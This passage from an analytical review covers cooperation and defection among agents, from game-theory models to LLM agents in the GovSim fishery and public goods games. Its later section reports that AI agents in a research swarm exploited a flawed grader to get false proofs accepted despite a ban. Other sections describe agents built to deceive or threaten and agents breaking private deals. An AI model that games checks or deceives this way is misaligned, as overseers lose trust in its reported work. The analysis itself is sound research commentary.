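| One malicious computer, and everyone knows | 8 | 0.61 |
| No malicious computer, but everyone fears one | 8 | 0.52 |
| Ten malicious computers, and everyone knows | 40 | 1.00 |

These are single equilibria, whereas the price of malice compares the worst equilibria, but they illustrate what Moscibroda and colleagues call the "Fear Factor". Ordinary computers normally install too little protection because their choices don't account for the benefit to their neighbours. Fear leads them to install more, which leaves them all better off.

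The malicious computer still does harm, so the ordinary ones do best when they guard against an attacker that doesn't exist. Kreps and colleagues found something similar for reciprocators, which could influence selfish players merely because those players believed reciprocators might be present. The benefit disappears when there are too many attackers. If ten of the 40 computers are malicious, an exposed computer has to assume it could be in a cluster of at least 11, so every ordinary computer buys protection and pays 1, slightly more than the average cost of 0.91 in the equilibrium without attackers.

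Gairing (2008), in *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games*, applies the price of malice to traffic. Players choose among resources, such as roads, that become slower as more players use them. Each player has a known probability of being malicious and trying only to delay the others. If this probability is the same for everyone and delays increase linearly with traffic, the average delay in any equilibrium is at most

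Δ + (3 + √(5 + 4Δ))/2

times the lowest possible delay without malice, where Δ is the expected number of malicious players. The limit is 4 with one malicious player and 9 with five. It depends on how many malicious players there are, whatever their share of the population, so in the worst case a few of them could do as much harm in a large system as in a small one.

Malicious players can also keep the others from settling on fixed choices. If a malicious player follows a selfish one onto a road, the selfish one moves to another, and the malicious one follows again. Gairing shows that when all the roads are identical and each player uses just one, fixed choices can form an equilibrium only if each player's probability of being malicious is at most one half. The number of players must also be a multiple of the number of roads, unless there are only two roads. Otherwise, an equilibrium requires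 players to choose at random.

In some of these games, malicious types reduce the delay in the worst equilibrium. Gairing's selfish players minimise their expected delay instead of guarding against the worst case, so malicious players can sometimes reduce delay even when nobody is extremely cautious.

### What each effect depends on

Jokers raise cooperation by changing which types of agent survive. The other agents don't have to know about them, but jokers have to do real damage and become common enough to displace the defectors. In the inoculation game, the ordinary players stay the same but change their choices because they believe there are malicious computers, even if there are none. An experimenter could tell the two effects apart by warning agents about disruptive members that don't exist, which could change choices in the inoculation game but would have no effect in the joker model.

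The joker model depends on two assumptions that would often fail outside it. Jokers escape the damage they cause, and they lose no points by carrying out sabotage. If they shared the damage equally with everyone in the group, a lone joker among defectors would lose 0.08 points in the example, while most defectors would lose nothing, and jokers could never spread. If jokers escaped the damage but lost even 0.1 points by carrying out sabotage, they would earn more than defectors only once they made up about a fifth of the population, so a single mutant would die out.

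Cooperators can return only if a single contributor can produce the common good. If a project needed at least two contributors, a lone cooperator among jokers would suffer the damage and get nothing back, and jokers would dominate permanently. The same would happen if cooperators died out and no new ones could appear, so the model needs either mutation or a very large population in which no type disappears completely.

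The inoculation effect depends on what the players know and how they judge risk. In the small ring, players who minimised their expected loss would probably also react to one malicious computer, because it would have a 50 per cent chance of being next to any given cluster. In a ring ten times as long, with 40 protected computers and a loss of 40, the chance would be only 5 per cent. A player with an unprotected computer in a cluster of nine would then expect to lose 0.95 and would not install protection. Only players who prepare for the worst would still install it.

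Fear of malicious agents helps a group only if the caution it causes also benefits others. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) finds that it is possible to fully offset the losses that arise when each member of a network chooses its own defence, even if some members are malicious. Fear is therefore not the only remedy when people protect themselves too little, and in other situations it makes things worse. Reynouard and colleagues give the example of employees who can connect to a slow server worth 1 to each user or a fast one worth 2. If more than a certain number use the fast server, it crashes and its users get nothing.

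Suppose ten employees share a fast server that can take four of them. If one employee is malicious and might connect just to crash it, only three of the other nine can safely use it. Together the nine earn 12 points, one fewer than if four of them used the fast server and the malicious employee stayed away. With four malicious employees, nobody else risks using the fast server.

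## Uncooperative agents in a shared fishery

An agent in a shared fishery can ruin everyone's livelihood by catching too many fish. Unlike the jokers, it profits from the damage until the fish run out. *The Subtle Art of Defection* places one uncooperative agent among three cooperative ones and measures how long their fishery lasts.

The setting comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. A lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch. The simulation then makes every catch public, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

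The remaining fish double each month, so the agents can take half the stock without reducing it. From a full lake, that is 50 tons a month, or 10 for each of the five agents in the standard version. *The Subtle Art of Defection* has four agents and gives the sustainable catch as 40 tons, also 10 each. That is 10 tons a month less than GovSim's rule allows.

### Six kinds of uncooperative agent

The researchers define six classes of uncooperative behaviour, each based on an idea from game theory or psychology. The table lists them by how long the lake lasted in tests with GPT-4.1-mini, longest first.

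| Class | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Punishment | Harms agents that break rules or compete with it, even at its own expense |
| Strategic deception | Makes promises that sound cooperative while planning to defect |
| Panic buying | Overfishes early because it fears that others will |
| Threat | Uses threats to make others give up fish or accept worse terms |
| Greedy exploitation | Takes more than its fair share, often behind polite language |
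| First-mover advantage | Acts early to set the terms, so that the others have only poor options left |

These classes don't all correspond to self-interest. A punishing agent is close to a reciprocator, since it cooperates until somebody breaks the rules. The deceiver resembles a trust-then-exploit agent. The greedy agent should be a payoff-maximiser, but it is also instructed to "Deplete the area as quickly as possible for personal benefit", which rarely catches the most fish.

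A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, turns each class into a detailed plan in four steps:

1. It writes five plans for the whole game. Each plan sets a catch and a message for every month, along with details such as the stock level at which panic begins.
2. It rejects plans that don't fit the class or the rules of the game.
3. It scores the others on how well they fit the class, how much the agent would gain, how hard the plan would be to detect and how persuasive the messages are. The plan with the highest average becomes the agent's instructions.
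4. After each month, it edits the rest of the plan to take account of what the other agents have said and done, changing as little as possible.

The sample plans show some weaknesses in this procedure. In one, a greedy agent announces that it doesn't care about tomorrow, yet the plan received a perfect score for being hard to detect. In another, a punishing agent threatens to take 40 tons a month permanently if anyone catches more than 8. Cooperative agents normally take 10, so their usual catch would trigger the punishment. The plan also includes a prediction, made before the game begins, that a particular agent will break the limit in month seven.

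### What one agent in four did to the lake

The researchers compared all-cooperative groups with groups in which one of the four agents was uncooperative. Overuse is the percentage of catches above the sustainable level. The results for uncooperative agents are averages over the six classes.

| Model | Months survived, all cooperative | Months survived, one uncooperative | Overuse, all cooperative | Overuse, one uncooperative |
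|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 8.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 34.0% | 76.7% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24.4% | 31.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 43.0% | 80.0% |

The paper's abstract claims perfect stability for cooperative agents, but only the two GPT models achieved it. Mistral 7B's agents emptied the lake in the first month even without an uncooperative member, so adding one could not make the fishery collapse sooner. Piatti and colleagues attribute most such failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences, so an agent can overfish without being greedy.

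Of the six classes, greedy and first-mover agents destroyed the lake fastest and caused the most overuse, followed by threatening agents and panic buyers. The lake lasted longer with deceptive agents. Punishing agents did the least harm because they normally act only after somebody else has overfished. With GPT-4.1-mini, the lake lasted an average of 5.2 months across all six classes, and no run reached the twelfth month.

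The damage depended heavily on how the researchers built the uncooperative agent. They combined survival, catch, equality and overuse into a "system health" score, which was 100 for the cooperative group. The score was 51.1 when the agent followed a single plan that nobody had checked or improved, and 16.1 when the researchers used all four steps to build it. One agent in four was uncooperative in both cases, so the results apply to a carefully selected opponent and can't be generalized to every population that is one-quarter uncooperative.

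The health score also exaggerates the differences between cooperative and uncooperative groups. The scores reported for the six models are consistent with dividing each measure by the higher of the model's two results, one from its cooperative group and one from its group with an uncooperative agent. The group with an uncooperative agent always had more inequality and overuse, so it automatically scored zero on both. Mistral 7B's cooperative group scored 64 even though it lost its lake in the first month.

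The researchers also tried threats in two other GovSim settings, a shared pasture and a polluted river, and the health score fell to 20 or below in all three settings. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) points out that the three settings are mathematically equivalent and differ only in the story told to the agents, so they do not test different kinds of resource.

### The 96.7 per cent accuracy

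*The Subtle Art of Defection* reports that its method produced the intended behaviour with 96.7 per cent accuracy. This figure comes from 30 conversations in the fishery, five for each class. The researchers distributed them among three human annotators, who found the intended behaviour in 29. The one failure was in panic buying according to the text, but in strategic deception according to the table of results.

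Thirty conversations is a small sample, and a method that worked only 85 per cent of the time would do at least this well in about one test in twenty. The annotators also didn't rate any games with only cooperative agents, so the test doesn't measure how often they would have seen greed or deception where there was none.

A language model that read the conversations usually identified threatening and greedy agents but missed most deceivers and panic buyers. But under GovSim's rules, the other agents learn what everyone caught, so they could expose a deceiver by comparing its catch with its promise.

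### The lake month by month

Suppose four agents share a lake holding 100 tons of fish and agree to take 10 tons each, but one secretly takes 25. The total catch is 55 tons, and the remaining 45 double to 90. After the same catch in the second month, 35 tons remain and become 70. After the third, 15 remain and become 30. In the fourth month the agents try to take 55 tons again and empty the lake.

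*Kant-Q* (2026), which rebuilt the GovSim fishery to test a learning algorithm, reports that when agents ask for more fish than there are, GovSim hands out the fish one ton at a time to randomly chosen agents that still want more. By the end, the greedy agent has about 83 tons and each of the others has about 37. If every agent had taken 10 tons a month for a full year, each would have had 120.

An illustration in *The Subtle Art of Defection* uses the same catches but has the lake last until month seven. It seems to subtract only the 15 tons by which each month's catch exceeds 40. Even then, by the fifth month the lake would hold less than the 55 tons the agents are supposed to catch.

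The greedy agent would have done much better by taking 20 tons instead of 25. The total catch would have been exactly 50, and the lake would have refilled every month. If the others always took 10, an agent maximising its own payoff would take 20 tons a month for eleven months and the remaining 70 in the last, for a total of 290. So the lake's early collapse shows the effect of the greedy agent's bad planning as well as its selfishness.

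The example also shows why overuse doesn't measure how many agents are uncooperative. Suppose an agent overuses the lake whenever it takes more than a quarter of that month's sustainable catch. The greedy agent does so in all four months. The others do so in the third and fourth, because the fish stock has shrunk and their usual 10 tons now exceed that share. Overuse therefore occurs in 10 of the 16 catches, or 63 per cent, although three of the four agents have kept to the agreement.

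### What the other three can do

The other agents can save the lake if they cut their own catch early enough. The table shows the stock at the start of each month, assuming the greedy agent keeps taking 25 tons a month.

| | Others keep taking 10 | Others cut back from month 2 | Others cut back from month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Month 3 | 70 | 94 | 70 |
| Month 4 | 30 | 100 | 72 |
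| Month 5 | 0 | 100 | 76 |
| Month 7 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Greedy agent's total catch | 83 | 300 | 300 |
| Total catch of each other agent | 37 | 94 | 80 |

If the other agents respond in the second month, they need to limit themselves to 6 tons each for only two months and can then take 8. If they wait until the third month, they have to limit themselves to 3 tons each for four months before they can take 8. By the fourth month it is too late. Even if they catch nothing, the greedy agent leaves only 5 tons, which grow to 10, and then it takes all 10.

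By yielding to the greedy agent, the others more than double their own catch, but they also reward it with 300 tons. The threatening agent is instructed to demand that they yield, claiming 25 tons a month and threatening to destroy the lake if anyone objects. Retaliation would be even worse for the others, because if they also asked for 25 tons each in the second month, they would empty the lake at once. As in a public goods game, they can't withhold cooperation from one agent without hurting one another.

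Cutting back by the right amount also requires a calculation that many models do badly. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch without discussion, they chose a sustainable one at most 30 per cent of the time. In a separate test, models had to estimate what the other agents would take and work out the sustainable catch. Their accuracy on this test accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in how long the fish lasted in different models' lakes.

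The agents can also try to persuade the greedy agent to take less. Piatti and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o by letting four agents establish a norm for three months, then adding a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. Across three settings with five runs each, the resource survived the full year in 5 of 15 runs (33 per cent), compared with 8 of 15 (53 per cent) without a newcomer. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and then reduced it after talking to the others.

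That newcomer had a selfish goal that a smaller catch could serve. The greedy agent in *The Subtle Art of Defection* had instructions not to compromise, so good arguments were less likely to influence it. This may be one reason no group of GPT-4.1-mini agents survived, although the two experiments also used different models.

Formal penalties could help when argument fails, but agents may not adopt them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version of GovSim in which agents can make their own laws, fine those that catch too much, redistribute fish or expel a member. The agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including expulsions, but voted them down.

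### Why one agent is decisive in a small group

One uncooperative agent makes up a quarter of a group of four. To see how much this matters, suppose that a group of any size would take 40 tons a month if everyone cooperated, and that a greedy agent takes 2.5 times its share, as in the example. If greedy agents make up a share x of the group, the total catch is

40(1 + 1.5x).

This exceeds the sustainable 50 tons when x is above one sixth. A group of six could just tolerate one greedy agent, and a group of 100 could tolerate 16. A group of four can't tolerate any, because one greedy agent is already a quarter of the group, and the lake is then certain to collapse unless somebody changes behaviour.

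The margin between the planned catch and the sustainable one matters just as much. If 100 cooperative agents planned to take the full 50 tons, a single greedy agent would raise the total to 50.75. The lake would start the second month with 98.5 tons, the fifth with 77.5 and the seventh with 5.5, because the shortfall doubles each time the stock does.

An agent that can take as much as it likes can also decide the outcome for the whole group, however large the group is. GovSim lets any agent ask for all the fish in the lake. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) includes a variant that gives one agent the formal right to seize everything left in the common pool.

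### Altruistic, selfish and mixed villages

In GovSim, catching too little wastes fish but endangers nobody. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a fishery where agents can also starve. Ten villagers share a lake that can hold 300 fish. Each villager chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to its effort and the stock. It eats a fixed number of fish per round and dies if its savings fall below zero. A run ends when the fish stock collapses or the first villager starves.

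If R fish remain after the harvest, the stock grows by

rR(1 − R/300).

The growth rate r is 0.2 in a harsh environment and 0.6 in a rich one. Growth is greatest when the lake holds 150 fish. At that level, the lake adds 15 fish per round in the harsh environment (1.5 per villager) and 45 in the rich one (4.5 per villager).

The first villagers were simple rule-based agents. Altruistic ones began with an effort between 0.2 and 0.5, and selfish ones between 0.7 and 1. Gupta and colleagues compared all-altruistic, half-and-half and all-selfish villages, with 100 runs of each. The villagers could imitate one another, and were more likely to copy those that had accumulated more. They could also punish anyone whose catch exceeded the median of the limits they proposed.

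In the harsh environment, altruistic villages lasted longest, because selfish ones overfished. In the rich environment, altruists caught too little and sometimes starved even though fish were plentiful, so selfish villages did better, and mixed villages did best. Gupta and colleagues explain that a mixed village starts with a wider range of behaviour, so villagers have more behaviours to copy. In an all-altruistic village, nobody initially fishes with an effort above 0.5, so a hungry villager has no harder-working neighbour to copy.

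However, the mixed village also starts with a different mean effort, 0.6, compared with 0.35 for altruists and 0.85 for selfish villagers. An effort of about 0.6 may simply suit the rich lake, since villages of language-model agents later adopted that level. A village where everyone started at 0.6 would show whether the variety matters or only the average.

Punishment is another possible explanation. In the study's list of settings, selfish villagers punished violations 40 to 50 per cent of the time and altruists at most 10 per cent, but the accompanying text describes altruists as punishing more. If the list is right, selfish villagers also did most of the punishing in the mixed village.

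### The same villages with language models

Gupta and colleagues then simulated the villages with seven language models. Each agent started with a personal strategy, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" for an altruist or "Take as much as you can before others do" for a selfish villager. In every round, the agents saw one another's effort and earnings, revised their strategies and voted on a common policy. They ran each combination of model, village and environment ten times, with up to 50 rounds per run.

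In the harsh environment, altruistic villages run by the larger models again survived longer, while those run by the smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting strategies. In the rich environment, selfish villages run by the smaller models often lasted longer. Villages run by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 survived about 30 rounds regardless of how they started, and those run by DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit. The mixed village was not consistently the best.

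Gupta and colleagues attribute this to how the agents learn. Rule-based villagers copy a successful neighbour's effort directly, whereas language-model villagers only read about their neighbours and decide for themselves what to do, so their behaviour stays closer to their initial strategy.

This could be especially dangerous in a mixed village. At the starting averages, a selfish villager catches about 2.4 times as much as an altruist and also depletes the lake they share. An altruist that doesn't raise its effort may therefore starve sooner than it would among other altruists, and a single death ends the run. Rule-based altruists can avoid this by copying a richer neighbour in time.

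But some results suggest that the initial strategies had too little influence rather than too much. At the end of the runs, villagers' norms depended more on the model than on whether the villagers had started as altruistic or selfish. In the rich environment, the model explained 28 per cent of the variation in survival time, and the composition of the village explained only 2 per cent. In the harsh environment, composition again explained 2 per cent by itself, and differences in its effect between models explained another 11 per cent.

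Voting may also have removed the variety that helped the rule-based villages, because every agent received the winning policy before choosing its effort. In sample policies from the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1's agents recommended full effort at the start and an effort of 0.6 by round 10. GPT-4o's agents made the same change by round 30.

Gupta and colleagues tested the effects of voting and imitating successful neighbours by removing one or both from villages run by three of the models. Villages with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 17.6 for those with only imitation and 27.1 for those with only voting. Selfish villages with only voting lasted 38.2 rounds, and sometimes outlasted villages that had both. Gupta and colleagues suspect that selfish agents who could see their neighbours' results imitated villagers who were succeeding only in the short term.

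## Populations whose types were observed, not assigned

Gupta and colleagues decided in advance which villagers were altruistic and which were selfish. Other researchers give every agent the same instructions and sort them afterwards by what they did. These types depend on what each agent had a chance to do and on where the researchers set the boundaries between types.

### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

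In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. To study how a large group of agents collaborates, they asked 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Some of the conjectures were easy exercises and others were unsolved problems. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had the same core instructions and differed at the start only in a randomised mathematical persona.

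The agents could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a shared library. The platform added every proof that passed an automatic grader to this library. The agents' instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt and reject the submission with zero credit, but only the grader enforced this, and it had a flaw.

The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes. Then an agent called prover-theta, which was stuck on a problem, found a way to get false proofs accepted. Over the next 27 minutes, the group "solved" the remaining 34. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* and Clark, in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter about AI research, give the same four groups and the same shares:

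| Group | Share | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the ban and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat, and warned others or protested |
| Unaware solvers | 62% | Never noticed the cheating |

The groups are based on what the agents did and wrote. A convert differs from an exploiter only in having hesitated, which would show mainly in its messages and notes. Neither account says whether people or a language model sorted the agents, or how they settled unclear cases. Some cases were unclear, because Clark reports that two of the converts, which had cheated, also sent the organisers technical reports on how to fix the grader. An agent that noticed the fraud and carried on with honest work without reporting it would fit none of the four descriptions. Perhaps no agent did that, or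 perhaps a few did and were counted as unaware.

The groups also don't exactly match the types in designed populations. The exploiters acted like payoff-maximisers. The converts, who were honest until they saw others cheat, acted like reciprocators. But prover-beta, a whistleblower, also withdrew its cooperation, writing in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored integrity.

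### How the cheating spread

The method for getting false proofs accepted spread mostly through the shared library. Agents that searched the library for useful techniques found such proofs, worked out how they had passed the grader, and saved the method in their own files. Later, agents also shared it in messages.

The platform permanently assigned each problem to the first agent whose proof passed, so every false proof took a problem away from the honest agents. The group solved one problem every 90 seconds in the honest phase. With the exploit, it got through one every 48 seconds, even though the agents could not have expected to prove some of the conjectures honestly.

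Some converts saw false proofs being accepted and concluded that the warning was a bluff. Others gave up after cheats repeatedly beat them to problems they were trying to solve honestly.

The warning was a weak deterrent even for an agent that believed it. An agent caught cheating would get zero credit, the same as for failing to prove a conjecture. An agent that couldn't solve a problem therefore had little to lose by cheating on it, and cheating would raise its expected credit unless detection was certain. If a detected agent had also lost its credit for k earlier problems, cheating on a problem it couldn't otherwise solve would have raised its expected credit only if the chance of detection was below 1/(1 + k), which is 50 per cent for one earlier problem and 20 per cent for four.

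### Why the whistleblowers couldn't stop it

By these figures, the whistleblowers outnumbered the cheats 24 to 14. Prover-beta checked the library and told three other agents that the library's proofs were fake. Another agent, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw in its own test, declined to use it, filed a bug report and posted a public warning. By then, prover-rho wrote, the exploit had already been used on every problem.

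The complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run. The agents themselves couldn't dispute a proof, delete it from the library or penalise whoever submitted it. Prover-beta's strike could only make matters worse, because it left more problems for the cheats. Warnings worked much better in Ren and colleagues' fraud network, because an agent that received one could refuse to send money. A warned agent in the swarm could work honestly but couldn't stop anyone from claiming the problem it was working on.

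Paglieri and colleagues attribute the failure to the design of the institution. Drawing on Elinor Ostrom's research into how communities govern shared resources, they recommend graduated sanctions and a procedure for resolving disputes. These powers might have helped, but the press describes no run that tested them, and agents may not use them, as the rejected laws in GovSim showed.

Paglieri and colleagues also point out that the open channels that spread the exploit let honest agents discover it. The Next Web goes further and concludes that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating. It wouldn't have stopped prover-theta, which found the flaw alone, but without the library the other agents that cheated would have had to find the flaw themselves. A run without the library would show how many could.

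### What a single run can show

Only 38 of the hundred agents knew about the exploit and so had a choice to make. Of these, 14 (37 per cent) cheated and 24 reported the exploit. If the other 62 had found out and split the same way, about 37 agents would have cheated in all. But they might have split differently, since agents that check a library closely may not be typical. The number willing to cheat could therefore be anything from 14 to 76.

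The shares also depend on timing. If prover-theta had found the flaw with five problems left, most of the agents that converted would probably not have had time to. And because all the agents read the same library, they are not a hundred independent observations. A single run can show that copies of one model, under the same ban, may divide into cheats and whistleblowers, but it can't establish how often that happens or what the usual shares are.

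The Next Web and tbreak both report that the split recurred in independent runs, so it was probably not due to chance. But they give only one set of percentages, with no range across runs. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports ten runs of a fifty-agent society. In every run, the agents mixed broadly at first, then settled into a sparse set of lasting pairs. This consistency is evidence of what such societies tend to do, which a single run could not provide.

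At least one agent, Prover-phi, guessed that the organisers had included the open problems to test whether agents would cheat. Some of the protest may therefore reflect how the model behaves when it thinks someone is assessing its honesty.

### Sorting people by a table of contributions

Experimental economists had long faced the same difficulty, because people can only show how they respond to situations they meet. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, avoided this by asking each person in advance how they would respond to every situation. Their 44 students played a public goods game once, in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.4 to each member of the group.

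The students first chose how many tokens to contribute. Then they filled in a table stating what they would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. A die roll picked one member of each group, whose contribution was then set by their table. If the other three had given 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the chosen member gave whatever their table listed for an average of 6. Any entry could therefore cost a student real money. Because nobody played again, students had no reputation to protect.

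A selfish player should enter zero in all 21 places. Thirteen of the 44 students did, which is where the figure of roughly 30 per cent free riders comes from. Twenty-two were conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose with those of the others. Six raised their contributions up to about the halfway point and then lowered them, and three followed some other pattern. Because the sample is small, even if the students were a random draw from a larger population, its share of free riders could plausibly lie anywhere between 18 and 44 per cent.

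Even here, types and conduct didn't match perfectly. The free riders gave 2.0 tokens on average in the ordinary decision, although their tables contained only zeros.

The mixture of free riders and conditional cooperators explains why contributions usually fall when people play repeatedly. Suppose a group has one free rider, who gives nothing, and three members who each give what the other members gave on average in the previous round. If the three start by giving 10 tokens each, they each give 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third, and less than 1 by the seventh. Fischbacher and colleagues found that most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others' average, so the decline should be even faster.

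### The same method with language models

*Same Method, Different Task* adapted this method to 540 agents from three models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four drew materials from a shared stock for eight periods, and each agent could take up to 36 units per period. Afterwards, each agent stated how much it would take for each of ten amounts the others might withdraw.

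The researchers sorted these schedules by their slope. They classed an agent as a "conditional withdrawer", the cooperative type, if it would take less as the others took more. Conditional withdrawers made up 92 to 100 per cent of each model's agents. None of the 493 agents that completed a schedule was a free rider, defined as an agent that would always take the maximum.

The study treats the conditional withdrawer as the counterpart of the human conditional cooperator, but the two respond to selfish partners in opposite ways. The human type gives less when others give less, so in a game about taking it would take more when others took more. The language-model agents instead took less, like the fishers who cut their catch to save the lake from a greedy neighbour. A group of such agents can preserve a resource that human conditional cooperators would run down. The gap between people and models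 widens if we compare human conditional cooperators with the agents that did match the others, because those agents made up at most 5 per cent in eight of the nine combinations of model and condition.

The ninth was Nova in a condition where payoffs had lasting consequences. Each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, paid 20 units every period, and left the game permanently if its reserve ran out. Only 51 per cent of the surviving Nova agents were conditional withdrawers, while 27 per cent matched the others and 22 per cent fitted no type. Nova's average schedule in this condition was nearly flat, at 16 to 18 units whatever the others took, so some of these agents may have been classified on the basis of a slight slope. The range of 92 to 100 per cent comes from the condition where payoffs had no consequences.

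The agents also could not free ride, because no agent's conduct affected any other. *Same Method, Different Task* acknowledges that agents always received what they asked for and that the stock could not collapse. The absence of free riders is therefore weak evidence of how these models would behave in a real dilemma. It does show that the agents acted on the story of scarcity rather than on the rules. An agent had to take at least 13.75 units a period on average to survive, and 22 to 32 per cent of agents, depending on the model, took too little and went bankrupt.

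The schedules also did not capture how the agents' behavior changed at the end of the game. When the payoffs had no consequences, Claude agents took 17.7 more units in the final period than in the middle of the game, and Llama agents took 9.2 more. This looked like last-round defection, though nearly all of these agents were classified as cooperative.

### From full cooperation to none

*Same Method, Different Task* found little variety within each model, but *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* found a great deal between models. In its basic experiment, five agents on the same model play a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each agent is told to maximise its own earnings. It receives 20 tokens a round and gets back 0.32 tokens for each one it contributes. An agent counts as cooperating in any round in which it contributes anything.

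The study ran this game without messages twice, in separate experiments. The last column adds public and private messages.

| Model | Cooperation, first experiment | Average contribution | Cooperation, second experiment | Second experiment, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12.0 | 55.5% | 93% |
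| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 8.4 | 97% | 100% |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 1.5 | 4.5% | 95% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0.0 | 0% | 62% |

The models at the top and bottom held the same ranks in both experiments, but Gemini and DeepSeek more or less swapped places. The study labels Gemini a reliable cooperator and DeepSeek a conditional one based on the first experiment, but the second would have supported the opposite labels. Neither experiment tests whether DeepSeek's contributions depend on those of others, which is what "conditional" means in the human study.

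Claude earned a perfect cooperation score by giving half its tokens on average because the bar was so low. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), another study of public goods games, counts anyone who gives 5 tokens or fewer as a free rider, including an agent that always gives 5 and would earn a perfect score under the lower bar. The study also sorts models by whether their contributions rise, fall, stay the same or swing back and forth over time.

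The two studies' results are less contradictory than they look. In the hierarchical study, Claude agents always cooperated and Qwen agents never did, so within each of these two models all agents behaved alike, as nearly all agents did in *Same Method, Different Task*. The hierarchical study also tested more models, told them to maximise their own earnings and gave them a game in which free riding, by keeping their tokens, was actually profitable. Two of the six models did it most of the time. Claude is the only model family in both studies, and it was cooperative in each.

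Models also differ widely in other comparisons. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A population split evenly between those two models would cooperate 36.5 per cent of the time if both kept their usual rates. Although it would contain only two kinds of agent, its average would be close to that of people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, who cooperate about 37 per cent of the time.

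A model's name does not establish its type, however. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model cooperated in every round, whereas Qwen Plus gave nothing in the hierarchical study's basic game. The people in the Prisoner's Dilemma study also behaved differently depending on their circumstances, cooperating 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5 per cent when partners changed.

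### How company and rules change a type

The hierarchical study then added a manager who could punish and reward. A manager can spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment, and each token costs the target 3. Withholding all 20 tokens gains a worker only 13.6, so a manager who spends 5 tokens punishing one free rider makes free riding unprofitable.

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, exchanging messages raised cooperation more than adding a manager did. The paper credits the manager with raising Grok's cooperation from 16 to 100 per cent, but the groups with a manager could also exchange messages, and messages alone raised it to 95 per cent. Qwen reached 62 per cent with messages alone and between 56 and 76 per cent with a manager as well, depending on how the group chose the manager.

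Qwen also cooperated far more often when grouped with Claude agents than with other Qwen agents. When one Qwen agent joined four Claude agents, with messages but no manager, the group cooperated 99.5 per cent of the time. Even if every failure to cooperate was Qwen's, it cooperated in at least 97.5 per cent of rounds.

The study concludes that a group without a manager can restrain one defector but not two, but one of its groups contradicts this. Qwen was the only habitual defector in a group with Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the group's cooperation rate was 85.5 per cent. If the other four always cooperated, Qwen cooperated in only about 28 per cent of rounds. Which cooperators are grouped with a defector may matter as much as how many there are, although each of these groups was run only twice.

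New rules also allowed behaviour that was impossible in the basic game. When the manager's job was unpaid, only Claude and Qwen agents offered private deals to win votes. With a salary of 5 tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents also offered them, but GPT-4o agents still did not. An experimenter who had sorted these models by the basic game alone would have put Claude and GPT-4o in the same type. Agents honoured only 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could trace. Elections rarely removed a manager. Groups running a single model re-elected theirs in all 27 votes, and mixed groups chose a new one in 4 of 48.

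### How copies come to differ

If copies of one model mostly behave alike, something outside the model must have divided the agents in the DeepMind swarm. The mathematical personas might have contributed, but in another experiment neither assigning personas nor varying the randomness of the models' output made copies differ as much as people do. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, placed copies of Llama 4 on the networks where people had earlier played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They measured the spread of individual cooperation rates as a standard deviation in percentage points.

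| Network | People | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has about four neighbours | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Between 2 and 16 neighbours | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| About four neighbours, reshuffled each round | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Between 2 and 16 neighbours, reshuffled each round | 20.9 | 8.9 |

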